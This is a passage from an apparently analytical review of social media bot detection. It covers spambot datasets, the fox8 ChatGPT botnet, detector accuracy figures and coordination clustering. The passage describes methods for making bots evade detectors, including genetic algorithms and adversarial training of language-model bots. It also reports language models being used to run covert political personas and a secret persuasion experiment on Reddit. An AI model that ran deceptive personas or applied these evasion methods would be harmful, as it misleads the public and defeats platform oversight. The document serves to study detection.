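| Retweeters of the Rome candidate | 2012 | 994 | 5% |
| Promoters of the phone app | 2014 | 3,457 | 4% |
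| Amazon advertisers | 2011 | 467 | 0% |
| Spammers from an earlier study | 2009 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Accounts posting links to scams | 2014 | 100 | 99% |
| Purchased fake followers | 2012 | 3,351 | 73% |

Twitter had suspended only 180 of the 4,918 social spambots, or less than 4 per cent. The creation dates don't support Cresci and colleagues' description of them as a new generation of bots. The fake followers date from about the same year as the Rome retweeters, and the scam accounts from the same year as the app promoters. Crude and careful bots were therefore operating at the same time, and Twitter mostly removed crude ones. Social spambots made up 52 per cent of the bots in the table at first and 73 per cent of those still online at the end. Their operators may well have designed them to avoid detection, but Twitter's removals would have made them more prominent in any case.

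The researchers also paid crowd workers ten cents for every five accounts they classified. They used answers only from workers who classified more than 70 per cent of hidden test accounts correctly. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority decided. The workers recognised 91 per cent of the crude bots, which posted job offers, but only 24 per cent of the social spambots. They also mistook 8 per cent of the people for bots.

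Studies that check a detector by hand may therefore miss careful bots. For example, the upper limit of 2.7 per cent bots among the flagged followers of German parties holds only if Gallwitz and Kreil could recognise every bot. If they recognised only 24 per cent of bots, as the crowd workers did, the share could be as high as 12 per cent. Most of the flagged accounts would still belong to people. Gallwitz and Kreil were probably better judges than the crowd workers, who earned two cents an account, because they looked at posting times and apps.

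The study compared several detectors on the Rome retweeters and the Amazon advertisers, each mixed with human accounts. The table gives recall for both groups and the false positive rate in the Rome test.

| Method | Recall, Rome | Recall, Amazon | False positive rate, Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 8% | 51% | 8% |
| BotOrNot, the early Botometer | 21% | 95% | 8% |
| Classifier by Chao Yang and colleagues, 2013 | 17% | 41% | 14% |
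| Clustering by Miller and colleagues, 2014 | 36% | 31% | 30% |
| Clustering by Ahmed and Abulaish, 2013, modified | 94% | 94% | 6% |
| Comparison of action sequences by Cresci and colleagues, 2016 | 97% | 86% | 2% |

The crowd workers flagged people as often as bots among the Rome accounts, so they did no better than guessing. Chao Yang and colleagues designed their classifier for bots that change to avoid detection, but it also missed most of both the Rome and Amazon bots. BotOrNot, however, caught 95 per cent of the Amazon advertisers, so the study's conclusion that no current detector could find the new bots accurately is too strong.

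The last two methods, which did best, compare accounts with one another. This gave them an advantage in the test, because the researchers had also identified the social spambots by looking for behaviour that accounts had in common. The method by Ahmed and Abulaish originally put all the accounts into one cluster, and the researchers replaced part of the method to make it work. The low recall of the single-account methods on the Rome bots is more convincing, since neither problem could have caused it.

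### Synthetic bots that resemble people

Researchers usually discover a new kind of bot only after it has been active for some time. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) tried to anticipate future bots by simulating them. They represented each account's last 2,000 actions as a string of letters, with different letters for tweets, replies and retweets. The last detector in the table uses the same representation. People's strings have much less in common than those of bots run by the same program, so if several accounts share the same long sequence of letters, one program may be running them all.

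The researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that makes random changes to candidate solutions, recombines them and keeps the best. It started with groups of identical artificial accounts and favoured the groups whose shared sequences most resembled those of 3,474 human accounts. After up to 20,000 generations, the groups came within 3 per cent of the human accounts on the study's measure of similarity. Earlier attempts to simulate human behaviour had been off by about 50 per cent or more.

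The detector that compares action sequences had caught 86 per cent of a group of real spambots, but it caught only 21 per cent of the synthetic ones. It also flagged 20 per cent of the people, so it could no longer distinguish people from bots. The clustering method by Miller and colleagues had a recall of 36 per cent on both real and synthetic bots. The experiment therefore shows no successful evasion of that method, which already missed most of the real bots.

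The synthetic bots' remaining weakness was that they mixed their actions almost evenly and unpredictably, whereas people tend to favour certain actions, such as tweeting over replying. Cresci and colleagues measured this with entropy, scaled so that 1 means completely unpredictable. The synthetic bots averaged about 1 and the people 0.8. A detector could also check entropy, but an operator who knew this could try to match human entropy too.

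Unlike the synthetic bots in these experiments, real operators have something to promote. The Rome accounts had to retweet the candidate to be of any use, and doing so at the same time made their sequences alike. The test also covered only the order of actions, so it does not show that such bots would evade a detector that looks at profiles and followers as well.

### What a public score gives an operator

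Botometer was free to use through a website and a programming interface, and by 2020 it was handling more than half a million requests a day. Journalists, researchers and ordinary users could check suspicious accounts, and so could operators. Without a public score, an operator learns that an account looks suspicious when the platform suspends it, which may happen months later. With a score, the operator can find out immediately, without losing the account, and can see how close it is to a common threshold. Version 3 of Botometer also gave separate scores for features such as timing and sentiment, which helped users understand a result but could also help an operator work out what had made an account look suspicious.

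It is hard to know how often operators used Botometer in this way, because their requests would look like anyone else's. In 2019, Yang and colleagues raised the related concern that published research on evading detectors might inspire bot makers and give them an advantage. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a detector. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser could measure Botometer's errors only because outsiders could request scores, and nobody outside Twitter could check the company's own detectors in this way. Since 2023, Botometer has given operators much less feedback, because its public archive has no scores for newer accounts.

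Laboratory experiments show that repeated feedback can help a bot evade detection. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Social Bot via an Adversarial Learning Framework*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language-model bot and a detector against each other for four rounds. The detector's F1 score (precision and recall combined) fell from 0.851 against the first version of the bot to 0.792, 0.652, 0.558 and finally 0.550, even though the researchers retrained the detector in every round. Only the text of the posts changed, while the accounts' profiles and connections stayed the same. The detector generally got better at recognising earlier versions of the bot. Detectors that are themselves language models are also vulnerable. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) reports attacks that reduced their accuracy by up to 48 per cent, and a defence combining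 several models that kept it at 86 per cent.

### Why retraining helps only for a time

In *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, Ferrara (2023) calls constant updating of detectors crucial. Botometer's early history seems to show that retraining on newly labelled bots works. A version trained on bots caught around 2010 had an AUC of 0.95 on accounts from the same collection, but only 0.85 on accounts that Varol and colleagues labelled several years later. When they added the newer accounts to the training data, the AUC rose to 0.94.

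Both changes probably overstate what happened. The newer collection had many difficult cases because its accounts were sampled evenly across the score range. The 0.94 comes from a test on old and new accounts together, while a classifier trained and tested only on the newer accounts reached 0.89.

Retraining also requires a steady supply of new labels, which are expensive. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues measured how quickly Botometer could learn from them by holding back one collection and adding its accounts to the training data 50 at a time, up to 800. Version 3 learned slowly because the more than 67,000 accounts already in its training data still had the most influence on its decision trees. Version 4 learned faster because its developers could train a separate forest on the new accounts without changing the others.

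This design also helped detect bots that were missing from the training data. Across six test collections, average recall rose from 42 per cent with version 3 to 84 per cent with version 4, and average precision rose from 52 to 64 per cent. However, two of the six collections included bots from a source also used in training. On a pooled test set, recall rose only from 77 to 86 per cent, and precision did not change.

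Labels can also become outdated. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues found 332 accounts labeled human that version 3 scored as human and version 4 as bots. Most of the 50 they inspected no longer deserved the human label. Some had been inactive for years, while others now sent spam or were controlled by outside apps. Three quarters of the 332 came from a collection published in 2011, which the developers then dropped from the training data.

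A retrained detector can still miss kinds of bot that nobody has labelled, as Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues found in *LOBO* (2018). Even when retraining works, the benefit may not last. *DRIFT* (2026) studied detectors of the web addresses that malicious software generates to contact its operators. Models trained on 2023 data had low error rates at first but deteriorated quickly on data from one or two years later.

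### People and AI models against adaptive bots

In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) examined whether people can find bots that adapt. The data came from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. Only 86 of the participants were active. The bots promoted four opinions, such as support for a wealth tax. They adapted through reinforcement learning, with rewards for gaining followers and changing opinions, and penalties when a detector suspended them. Participants reported accounts they suspected, but never learned whether they were right.

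The researchers combined the participants' reports, giving more weight to people who had been more accurate, and compared the result with AI detectors. In the first comparison, the detectors had been trained only on older Twitter data, except for the language models, which worked from a few examples. In the second, the detectors also learned from labelled accounts in the experiment.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
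|---|---|---|---|
| Human reports | 0.672 | 0.513 | 0.582 |
| BotBuster, trained on Twitter data | 0.564 | 0.600 | 0.582 |
| Best single model after training on the experiment | 0.709 | 0.793 | 0.749 |
| Weighted average of AI models | 0.831 | 0.675 | 0.745 |
| Weighted average of AI models and human reports | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.761 |

People missed many bots because they never reported most accounts. Of the 228 accounts that nobody reported, 38 were bots. Multiple reports about an account were stronger evidence than one. Among accounts with a single report, 47 per cent were bots, compared with 63 per cent of those with two and six of the seven with four. Participants did not get better at spotting bots over the five days. The weighting probably inflates the human result, because the researchers measured each person's accuracy on the same accounts they used for the comparison.

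La Gatta and colleagues conclude that combining people and AI models works better than using either alone. The combination does much better than people alone but only very slightly better than AI models alone. Adding human reports to the weighted average left recall unchanged and reduced wrongly flagged people from about 11 to 8. The researchers report their highest F1 score, 0.801, for a different combination based on voting, but the precision and recall they give for that method (0.741 and 0.746) imply an F1 of only about 0.74.

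The precision figures also depend on an unusually high base rate. One detector in the first comparison flagged every account, so its precision of 0.513 equals the proportion of accounts that were bots. At that base rate, the best combination's precision of 0.871 implies a false positive rate of roughly 10 per cent. If only 1 per cent of accounts were bots, the same method's precision would be below 7 per cent.

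Fresh labels from the experiment improved detection much more than human reports did. RFS, a detector that uses the same method as the one that suspended bots during the experiment, had F1 scores of 0.400 and 0.559 when trained on each of two Twitter collections. When trained on a third, it scored 0.678, but only because it flagged every account. After training on accounts from the experiment, it scored 0.723, so the bots were still detectable after adapting. But the training accounts included bots from the same four campaigns as the test accounts, so the result shows how well RFS can find the rest of a campaign when someone has already identified part of it.

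The researchers also retrained the detectors each day on accounts from previous days. Using human reports as labels improved one model's F1 score by 20 per cent on the fourth day but made the same model worse on other days. When the researchers trained the detectors on their own confident predictions, the largest improvement was 3 per cent and the largest drop was 7 per cent.

The experiment had no comparison group of non-adapting bots. The detectors trained on Twitter data may therefore have performed poorly because the bots adapted, because the network was unfamiliar, or both.

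### Whether detectors always trail

*A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) argues that researchers and platforms are "constantly one step behind" bot developers because they start building a new detector only after they notice bots that the old ones miss. Operators can use those bots freely in the meantime. Cresci describes three waves: crude bots until about 2011, then bots with more followers and more varied posts, and from 2016 bots that closely imitate people. Cresci's main example is the classifier by Chao Yang and colleagues, which worked well on the second wave but failed on the third.

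This is a convincing description of detectors that need labelled examples, because someone has to find a bot before labelling it. The history of successive waves is less certain, because the crude and careful bots in the 2017 study date from roughly the same years. A detector that lags behind can still make bots more expensive to run, so the lag doesn't necessarily make detection futile.

Suppose an account costs 50 cents to set up and earns its operator 10 cents a day. If the platform removes 10 per cent of such accounts each day, an account lasts ten days on average and earns a dollar. If it removes 25 per cent, an account lasts four days on average and earns 40 cents, so the operator loses money even though the detector misses three quarters of the bots on any given day.

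Detection has raised costs, though not always by enough to matter. According to Cresci, fake followers could cost as little as 12 dollars per thousand. Only about a quarter of those bought for the 2017 study were still online when the researchers checked. At that survival rate, a customer who wanted to end up with a thousand would have to buy about 3,900 for 47 dollars, which is nearly four times the original price but still easily affordable for many customers.

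Careful bots advertise less, so their operators need more accounts to reach the same audience. The app promoters averaged only 124 tweets each, and most of those were harmless messages that advertised nothing. Someone trying to win an election may accept the expense of extra accounts more readily than someone selling followers.

The harmless messages were easy to produce because the Rome accounts mostly posted other people's words. Conversation was harder to automate. Dozens of people tried to talk to those accounts, often by replying to a quotation, but a script that only posts quotations and retweets a candidate cannot answer them sensibly. A language model can do so with little effort, which removes one obstacle to passing as a person.

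## Detecting accounts whose posts are written by language models

Between late 2022 and April 2023, thousands of Twitter accounts posted the phrase "as an AI language model". ChatGPT often used it when refusing a request, and some operators were evidently posting its answers without reading them. Yang and Menczer (2023) used the phrase to find a network of 1,140 accounts, which they described in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* and named fox8 after one of the websites it advertised. Researchers still test detectors on fox8 because most other collections of LLM-driven accounts come from simulations.

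### How leaked refusals exposed fox8

The search found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, but most of these were probably not bots. When Yang and Menczer inspected a sample of 100 accounts, they judged 76 to be people posting or retweeting ChatGPT's answers. Among the rest, they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three websites. The sites looked like news outlets, but they took all their articles from real ones and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The 1,140 accounts in fox8 are those that posted the phrase and linked to at least one of these sites.

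The leaked messages give some idea of what the operator had asked for. Of 1,205 such tweets, 81 per cent were refusals to write harmful or hateful content, and 12 per cent were replies to requests that ChatGPT could not carry out, such as looking up a tweet. Harmless requests rarely lead to a refusal, so these figures do not show that most of the botnet's posts were abusive. A simple keyword filter would have stopped the leaks, so testing a detector on fox8 means testing it on a careless operator's bots.

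Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. They had stolen selfies, an average of 74 followers and 150 tweets, and a mixture of original posts, replies and retweets. But each account followed about 13 others in the botnet, with little variation, whereas follower counts on Twitter normally vary a great deal. Any two of the bots were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as any two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase. The bots also had similar mixes of posts, replies and retweets. Yang and Menczer suspect that a single program chose each type of action according to fixed probabilities and that ChatGPT only wrote the text.

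Botometer's recall on fox8 was close to zero with the threshold at the midpoint of its scale, for both the overall score and the scores for particular types of bot. Yang and Menczer were not surprised, since Botometer's training data predate ChatGPT.

### An F1 of 0.84 and 815 flagged accounts

Since Botometer failed, Yang and Menczer tried detectors of machine-written text. GPTZero gave all the bots' tweets a near-zero probability of being machine-written, even those in which ChatGPT identified itself. A classifier that OpenAI released in January 2023 did better. It scored each text from 0 to 100, and Yang and Menczer averaged the scores of each account's tweets.

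They tested this method on fox8-23, a collection that combines the 1,140 bots with 1,140 human accounts from older research. The average score was 57.7 for the bots and 48.6 for the human accounts. With a threshold of 52.7, which gave the best result on these same accounts, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.84. Flagging every account would have given an F1 score of 0.67, because half the accounts were bots.

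The method also flagged many people in this test. The bots' scores had a standard deviation of 2.6 and the people's 9.7. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the threshold would catch about 97 per cent of the bots and flag about 34 per cent of the people. Those two rates give an F1 of 0.84, the same as the published figure.

Yang and Menczer then applied the method to a random sample of Twitter accounts from May 2023. Of the 1,986 with at least one suitable English tweet, it flagged 815, or 41 per cent. If 1 per cent of the accounts were LLM-driven, the sample contained about 20. Even if the method caught all 20, its precision would be about 2.5 per cent (20/815), and the other 795 accounts would have been flagged by mistake. Yang and Menczer inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious, but could not show that a language model had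 written those accounts' posts.

OpenAI later withdrew the classifier because it was not reliable enough.

### Why short posts defeat text detectors

Many of the wrongly flagged accounts had only one or two very short tweets. OpenAI's classifier scored both "thank you" and "amen" above 60, although text that short doesn't show whether a person or a program wrote it.

In longer texts, language models and people differ slightly in many ways, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it. A single word is very weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates. Suppose the average score per word differs by 0.2 standard deviations between human and machine-written text, and that the words are independent. After n words, the gap between the total scores is 0.2 × √n standard deviations. The table shows how well a detector could distinguish the two kinds of text.

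| Words | Gap in standard deviations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.62 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 400 | 4 | above 0.99 |

If a better model halves the difference per word between its text and human text, a detector needs four times as many words to be equally accurate. Words in real text are not independent, so a detector would need more text than this example suggests.

Detectors trained on social media posts do much better on short texts than general-purpose detectors. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) built a training set by having language models impersonate real users. They started with 73,521 messages by 6,326 people on Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages. For each message, a language model wrote a short description of the author based on their earlier conversations. A second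 model then wrote a reply at the same point in the discussion, about as long as the original message. In half the cases, the second model also saw five similar conversations the person had taken part in. The researchers replaced long dashes and curly quotation marks in the output unless the person had used them, because these can reveal that a language model wrote the text.

The dataset contains 263,594 pairs of human-written and machine-written messages. The labels on the machine-written half are certain because the researchers generated the text themselves. In the human half, the Reddit messages date from 2018 or earlier, before people had access to such language models, but some of the Telegram messages may come from bots.

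The team trained several detectors on these pairs and tested them on messages from other users. The table compares the most accurate detector, based on the language model XLM-RoBERTa, with Fast-DetectGPT. Fast-DetectGPT needs no training examples and relies on statistical patterns in the wording.

| Length of message | AUC, detector trained on the pairs | AUC, Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 characters | 0.92 | 0.62 |
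| 50 to 150 characters | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Over 150 characters | 0.99 | 0.78 |

An AUC of 0.92 is very good for a message of at most 50 characters, but it is not enough to find rare bots. If the scores of human and machine-written messages followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 90 per cent of the machine-written messages would also flag about 24 per cent of the human ones. If 1 per cent of all messages were machine-written, fewer than 4 per cent of the flagged messages would be machine-written.

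The same two models wrote the training and test messages, so these results do not show how well the detector recognises text from an unfamiliar model. The detector's AUC was 0.98 on the smaller model and 0.96 on the larger, Qwen3-235B, while Fast-DetectGPT's fell from 0.74 to 0.63. Giving the models examples of a person's earlier conversations also made their text harder to detect. An operator could also fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of the desired style. *When Detection Fails*, a 2025 paper, reports that fine-tuning makes models' tweets more like human ones.

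### From single posts to whole accounts

For a fairer test, Trokhymovych and colleagues applied their detectors to fox8-23, which involved an unfamiliar model, platform and operator. The table gives the AUC for single messages and for accounts, where an account's score is the average of its messages' scores. OSM-Det is another team's detector, trained on machine-written social media text.

| Detector | Single messages, own test set | Single messages, fox8-23 | Accounts, fox8-23 |
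|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the pairs, XLM-RoBERTa | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Trained on the pairs, mBERT | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| Trained on the pairs, Gemma 3 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| OSM-Det | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

On single messages, the team's detectors lost most of their advantage over guessing. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because Yang and Menczer could not be sure that ChatGPT had written all of the botnet's tweets. Averaging over an account's messages largely made up for the drop. With only 20 messages per account, the mBERT version reached about 0.97.

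This improvement is large, but smaller than it would be if each message were independent evidence. In that case, assuming scores follow bell curves, the AUC would be above 0.99 after 20 messages. Averaging removes errors that differ from one message to the next, but someone whose normal style resembles a language model's will keep getting a high score however much they write.

The human accounts in fox8-23 may also make the task easier than it would be today. Their tweets date from years before ChatGPT, whereas the bots tweeted in 2023 and mostly about cryptocurrency, so differences in period and topic could help a detector separate them. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that the bots are easy to detect by current standards because they come from an early model and revealed themselves. They expect detectors that do well on fox8-23 to struggle with more advanced bots, and warn against using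 their own detector to ban accounts automatically.

### Simulated bots with certain labels

Researchers who want more LLM-driven accounts than fox8 provides usually have to create them. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulation because people are poor at labelling sophisticated bots and releasing large numbers of disguised bots on a real platform would be unethical. In a simulation, the researchers know which accounts are theirs, and the bots never reach a real platform.

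The BotSim-24 dataset combines 1,907 real Reddit users with 1,000 bots that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers copied a year of posts and comments from six news forums into a simulated version of Reddit. They instructed the bots to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and American politics, and to discuss other news as cover. At each step, the model received a selection of posts and chose an action, such as posting, commenting, liking or browsing further. The model therefore chose whom each bot answered, a choice the fox8 bots probably did not make with ChatGPT.

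The team trained and tested 11 existing types of detector on the collection. Those that used only numerical account data, such as posting frequency, reached 71 to 78 per cent accuracy. A detector that used only text reached 51 per cent, below the 66 per cent it would have got by labelling every account human. A graph neural network, which classifies each account using data about the accounts connected to it, had the highest accuracy, at 90 per cent.

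The graph methods succeeded partly because of how the simulation worked. The real users had written their comments before the bots existed, so bots replied to people but no person replied to a bot. A graph detector can learn this pattern, which would disappear on a real platform as soon as somebody answered a bot. When the researchers reversed some of the connections to imitate such replies, the graph detectors' performance initially fell.

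*LLM-BotGuard* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that combines text, account data and connections between accounts. Its text measures include punctuation, vocabulary, sentence counts and the amount of emotion expressed, according to a news item from the Auckland University of Technology (*New model accurately detects AI text*, 2025). Separate parts of the program, called experts, process the text measures and the account data, and a graph neural network adds information about how accounts interact.

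*BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, describes a successor to LLM-BotGuard that also tracks changes in posts and connections over time and represents the meaning of each sentence as a diagram. The main test was to sort accounts into people, traditional bots and LLM-driven bots. LLM-BotGuard was right 86 per cent of the time and BotDMM 88 per cent.

The LLM-driven bots in this test were partly artificial. The researchers took 3,000 traditional bot accounts from *twibot-2020* and replaced their tweets and profile descriptions with text from Chirper.ai. They also altered connections to imitate how such bots might choose whom to follow. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, a 2026 study of Chirper.ai, describes it as a platform similar to X whose only members are chatbots. A person writes a short description of a character, which then posts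 and follows others without that person's direct control.

Every account on Chirper is a chatbot, so its characters don't need to pass as human. A detector may learn to distinguish chatbot conversation on Chirper from tweets by people, which is probably easier than recognising a bot that is trying to blend in. The rest of the collection still has the problem that Hays and colleagues found in *twibot-2020*, where the verification badge reveals many of the labels.

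### TRACE-Bot without the posts

The highest scores for whole accounts come from Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*. Their detector uses three kinds of data:

- profile data, such as the name, description and numbers of followers, with the text converted into numbers by GPT-2
- the account's sequence of posts, replies and retweets, and how far a standard file-compression program can shrink it, since repetitive sequences shrink more
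- scores for each tweet from two detectors of machine-written text, one of which is Fast-DetectGPT

Wang and colleagues trained and tested TRACE-Bot on random parts of fox8-23 and, separately, of BotSim-24. It was 98.5 per cent accurate on fox8-23 and 97.5 per cent accurate on BotSim-24.

| Data used | Accuracy, fox8-23 | Accuracy, BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
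| Sequence of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Text-detector scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

Profile data alone did as well as the whole TRACE-Bot detector on fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24, so these results provide little evidence that TRACE-Bot recognises bots by their machine-written posts.

It is less clear which profile details distinguish the bots. Many fox8 profiles mention cryptocurrencies or blockchains, and Wang and colleagues' example of a correctly identified bot has "BTC" in its name. The training and test data both included accounts from this botnet, so a detector could do well by learning its operator's habits. In BotSim-24, a language model wrote the bots' usernames and descriptions. This may explain why TRACE-Bot, which uses that text, did much better than the detectors that Qiao and colleagues limited to numerical data.

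The paper also describes TRACE-Bot as robust against advanced bot strategies, but its robustness experiments varied only the amount of training data and the proportion of bots in it. They did not test TRACE-Bot on bots that changed their behaviour, had a different operator or used an unfamiliar language model. It would be more informative to train TRACE-Bot on one of the two collections and test it on the other, as Hays and colleagues did with older datasets.

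### How far simulated bots differ from real ones

In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) compared simulated bots with real accounts. They invented 169 characters for a fictional dispute over a song contest and used GPT-4.1-mini to create more. The final simulation had 45,745 accounts, which posted 77,037 tweets. For the real accounts, they used averages from an earlier study that had classified about 200 million X users as bots or humans.

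The table gives averages per post.

| Measure | Simulated bots | Real bots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Words expressing positive sentiment | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Words expressing negative sentiment | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other accounts | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

On all these measures, the real bots were much closer to people than to the simulated bots. A detector trained on the simulated accounts might therefore rely on hashtags and a lack of emotion, and miss real LLM-driven accounts that don't share these traits. However, most of the real bots were not LLM-driven, so some of the differences may come from the use of a language model rather than from the simulation.

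The sentiment figures also look suspicious. A simulation full of a singer's fans and critics should produce more than one positive word in every 300 posts, so the two studies may have counted differently. Other differences came directly from the set-up, such as the researchers' instruction to the model to include hashtags.

Ng and Carley then changed the instructions. Asking for complex sentences, or supplying an example, brought reading difficulty close to the human average. Supplying an example of a positive tweet raised the number of positive words per post from 0.003 to 0.53, still far below 3.10. Their bots' most distinctive features therefore depend heavily on a few lines of instructions, which any operator can rewrite.

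Tiny-BotBuster, a detector designed for earlier bots, gave the simulated accounts an average bot score of only 0.36 out of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.43. It often classified them as human, even though they differed greatly from people on some measures.

### What the scores imply when 1 per cent of accounts are LLM-driven

The papers on account detectors don't give false positive rates, but most publish enough figures to calculate them. On BotSim-24, for example, LLM-BotGuard had an accuracy of 90.84 per cent, an F1 of 0.8824 and a correlation of 0.8242 between its verdicts and the labels. These figures and the other detectors' scores in the same test fit a test set of 90 bots and 172 people, with LLM-BotGuard catching every bot and wrongly flagging 24 people. BotDMM missed two bots and wrongly flagged 10 people. TRACE-Bot's figures imply that it wrongly flagged 9 of 200 people on BotSim-24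 and 4 of 228 on fox8-23.

The table uses Bayes' rule, as before, to apply these rates to a population in which 1 per cent of accounts are LLM-driven. The figures for the two text detectors are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. For the detector by Trokhymovych and colleagues, the estimates also assume a threshold that catches 90 per cent of bots.

| Detector | Test accounts | Trained on the same botnet or simulation | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1% |
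|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | fox8-23 | no, but threshold fitted to it | 97% | 34% | 3% |
| LLM-BotGuard | BotSim-24 | yes | 100% | 14% | 7% |
| BotDMM | BotSim-24 | yes | 98% | 5.8% | 15% |
| TRACE-Bot | BotSim-24 | yes | 99.5% | 4.5% | 18% |
| Trokhymovych and colleagues, mBERT | fox8-23 | no | 90% | 2.5% | 27% |
| TRACE-Bot | fox8-23 | yes | 98.7% | 1.8% | 36% |

Detectors have clearly improved since 2023, but nearly two thirds of the accounts flagged by the best one, TRACE-Bot, would still belong to people. Its false positive rate on fox8-23 is about 16 times the 0.11 per cent needed for a precision of 90 per cent.

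TRACE-Bot's rate is also uncertain, because it is based on only four mistakes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.5 per cent, which would put precision between 67 and 18 per cent. Performance on new bots is even less certain, because four of the six rows come from detectors that had already trained on bots from the same source, and no row includes a language model released after 2024.

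Although TRACE-Bot has higher precision, the detector by Trokhymovych and colleagues has the more convincing result. It was trained on Reddit and Telegram messages and then caught Twitter bots that used a different model, but this test covered only one operator.

### Accounts on which a model also chooses the actions

In fox8, the language model seems to have done little more than write. Some operators have since given models more control. In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, published a threat report about a commercial operation with more than 100 fake political personas on Facebook and X. The operator used Claude to write comments and to decide whether each account should comment on, like or share a particular post. The personas were instructed to answer accusations of being bots with humour or sarcasm. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts,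 but none of their posts went viral.

A model that makes these choices can remove some of the regularities that exposed fox8. It can ignore a post that doesn't suit the persona, whereas a script with fixed probabilities would eventually reply to one. But the accounts will still have similarities because they have to promote what the customer is paying for.

Anthropic was able to investigate this operation because the operator was using its service. A company that runs the model can see the instructions given to it, which are much better evidence than the finished posts, but it cannot see what an operator does with a downloaded model on a private computer. Such reports therefore show that these accounts exist, but not how common they are.

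The reports also contain little evidence about whether the accounts persuade anyone. Ng and Carley cite a June 2025 statement by OpenAI's investigators that operations had not gained much engagement by using the company's models, but the operations a company catches may be less skilful than those it misses.

In the best-known test of persuasion by language models, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 model-written comments in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The test ran for about four months from November 2024. Some comments were posted under invented identities, such as a trauma counsellor. For some, a model first guessed the other person's age, gender and political views from their posting history. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the model-written comments changed people's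 minds several times as often as comments by ordinary users.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and condemned it, because nobody had consented to take part and the forum banned undisclosed machine-written comments. According to the draft, no user had suggested that a language model was writing the experiment's comments. But the forum's rules discourage people from accusing each other of bad faith, so suspicious readers may have said nothing, which weakens the evidence that the disguise worked.

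The Zurich accounts were not fully autonomous either, because the researchers checked each comment before it appeared. Outsiders usually cannot see such details and may not even know whether AI is involved, as with the accounts Arntz described on X.

### Machine-written text and the person behind the account

Even a perfect detector of model-written text would flag people who use a model to polish their own posts, and these people could easily outnumber the accounts run by language models.

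Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 accounts are LLM-driven, and 5 per cent of the other 99,000 belong to people who regularly use a model to write their posts. A text detector that made no mistakes would flag all 1,000 LLM-driven accounts and 4,950 people's accounts, so only 17 per cent of the flagged accounts would be LLM-driven. A better text detector could not raise this figure, because every flagged account does post machine-written text.

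In the search that uncovered fox8, about three quarters of the sampled accounts that had posted the phrase "as an AI language model" seemed to belong to people, even though the phrase was a very clear sign of ChatGPT's writing. Many of these people were openly sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers. A detector that examined only the wording would have treated them like the bots.

Human writing is equally poor evidence that a person runs an account. More than a third of the fox8 bots' tweets were retweets or quotations of other accounts' posts, and the retweeted text could easily have come from people. An operator can also use a language model only to choose whom to follow and what to share, which leaves no generated text for a detector to find.

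## Detecting groups of accounts under common control

Coordination detection compares accounts with each other instead of scoring each one alone. Forty accounts that repeatedly share the same obscure web pages within minutes of each other probably have one operator, even if each would pass for a person.

### From shared links to clusters

Many studies follow a procedure that Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) describe in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*:

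1. Choose a trace, which is any recorded behaviour that independent users would be unlikely to have in common. Examples are shared links, reposts, posting times and near-identical text.
2. Represent each account by a list of numbers, such as how often it shared each link.
3. Compute the similarity of each pair of accounts.
4. Keep a tie between two accounts only if they are very similar.
5. Read off the clusters, which are groups of accounts connected by these ties.

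The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. If a_j and b_j are the numbers of times that accounts A and B shared link j, then

similarity = Σ a_j b_j / (√Σ a_j² × √Σ b_j²).

The result is 0 if the accounts have no link in common and 1 if they shared the same links in the same proportions. In the following example, three accounts share two pages of an obscure website and one popular news story.

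| Account | Obscure page 1 | Obscure page 2 | Popular story |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

For A and B, the top of the formula is 2×2 + 2×1 + 3×3 = 15 and the bottom is √17 × √14, so their similarity is 0.97. C also has a similarity of 0.73 with A and 0.80 with B, but only because all three shared a story that everybody was sharing.

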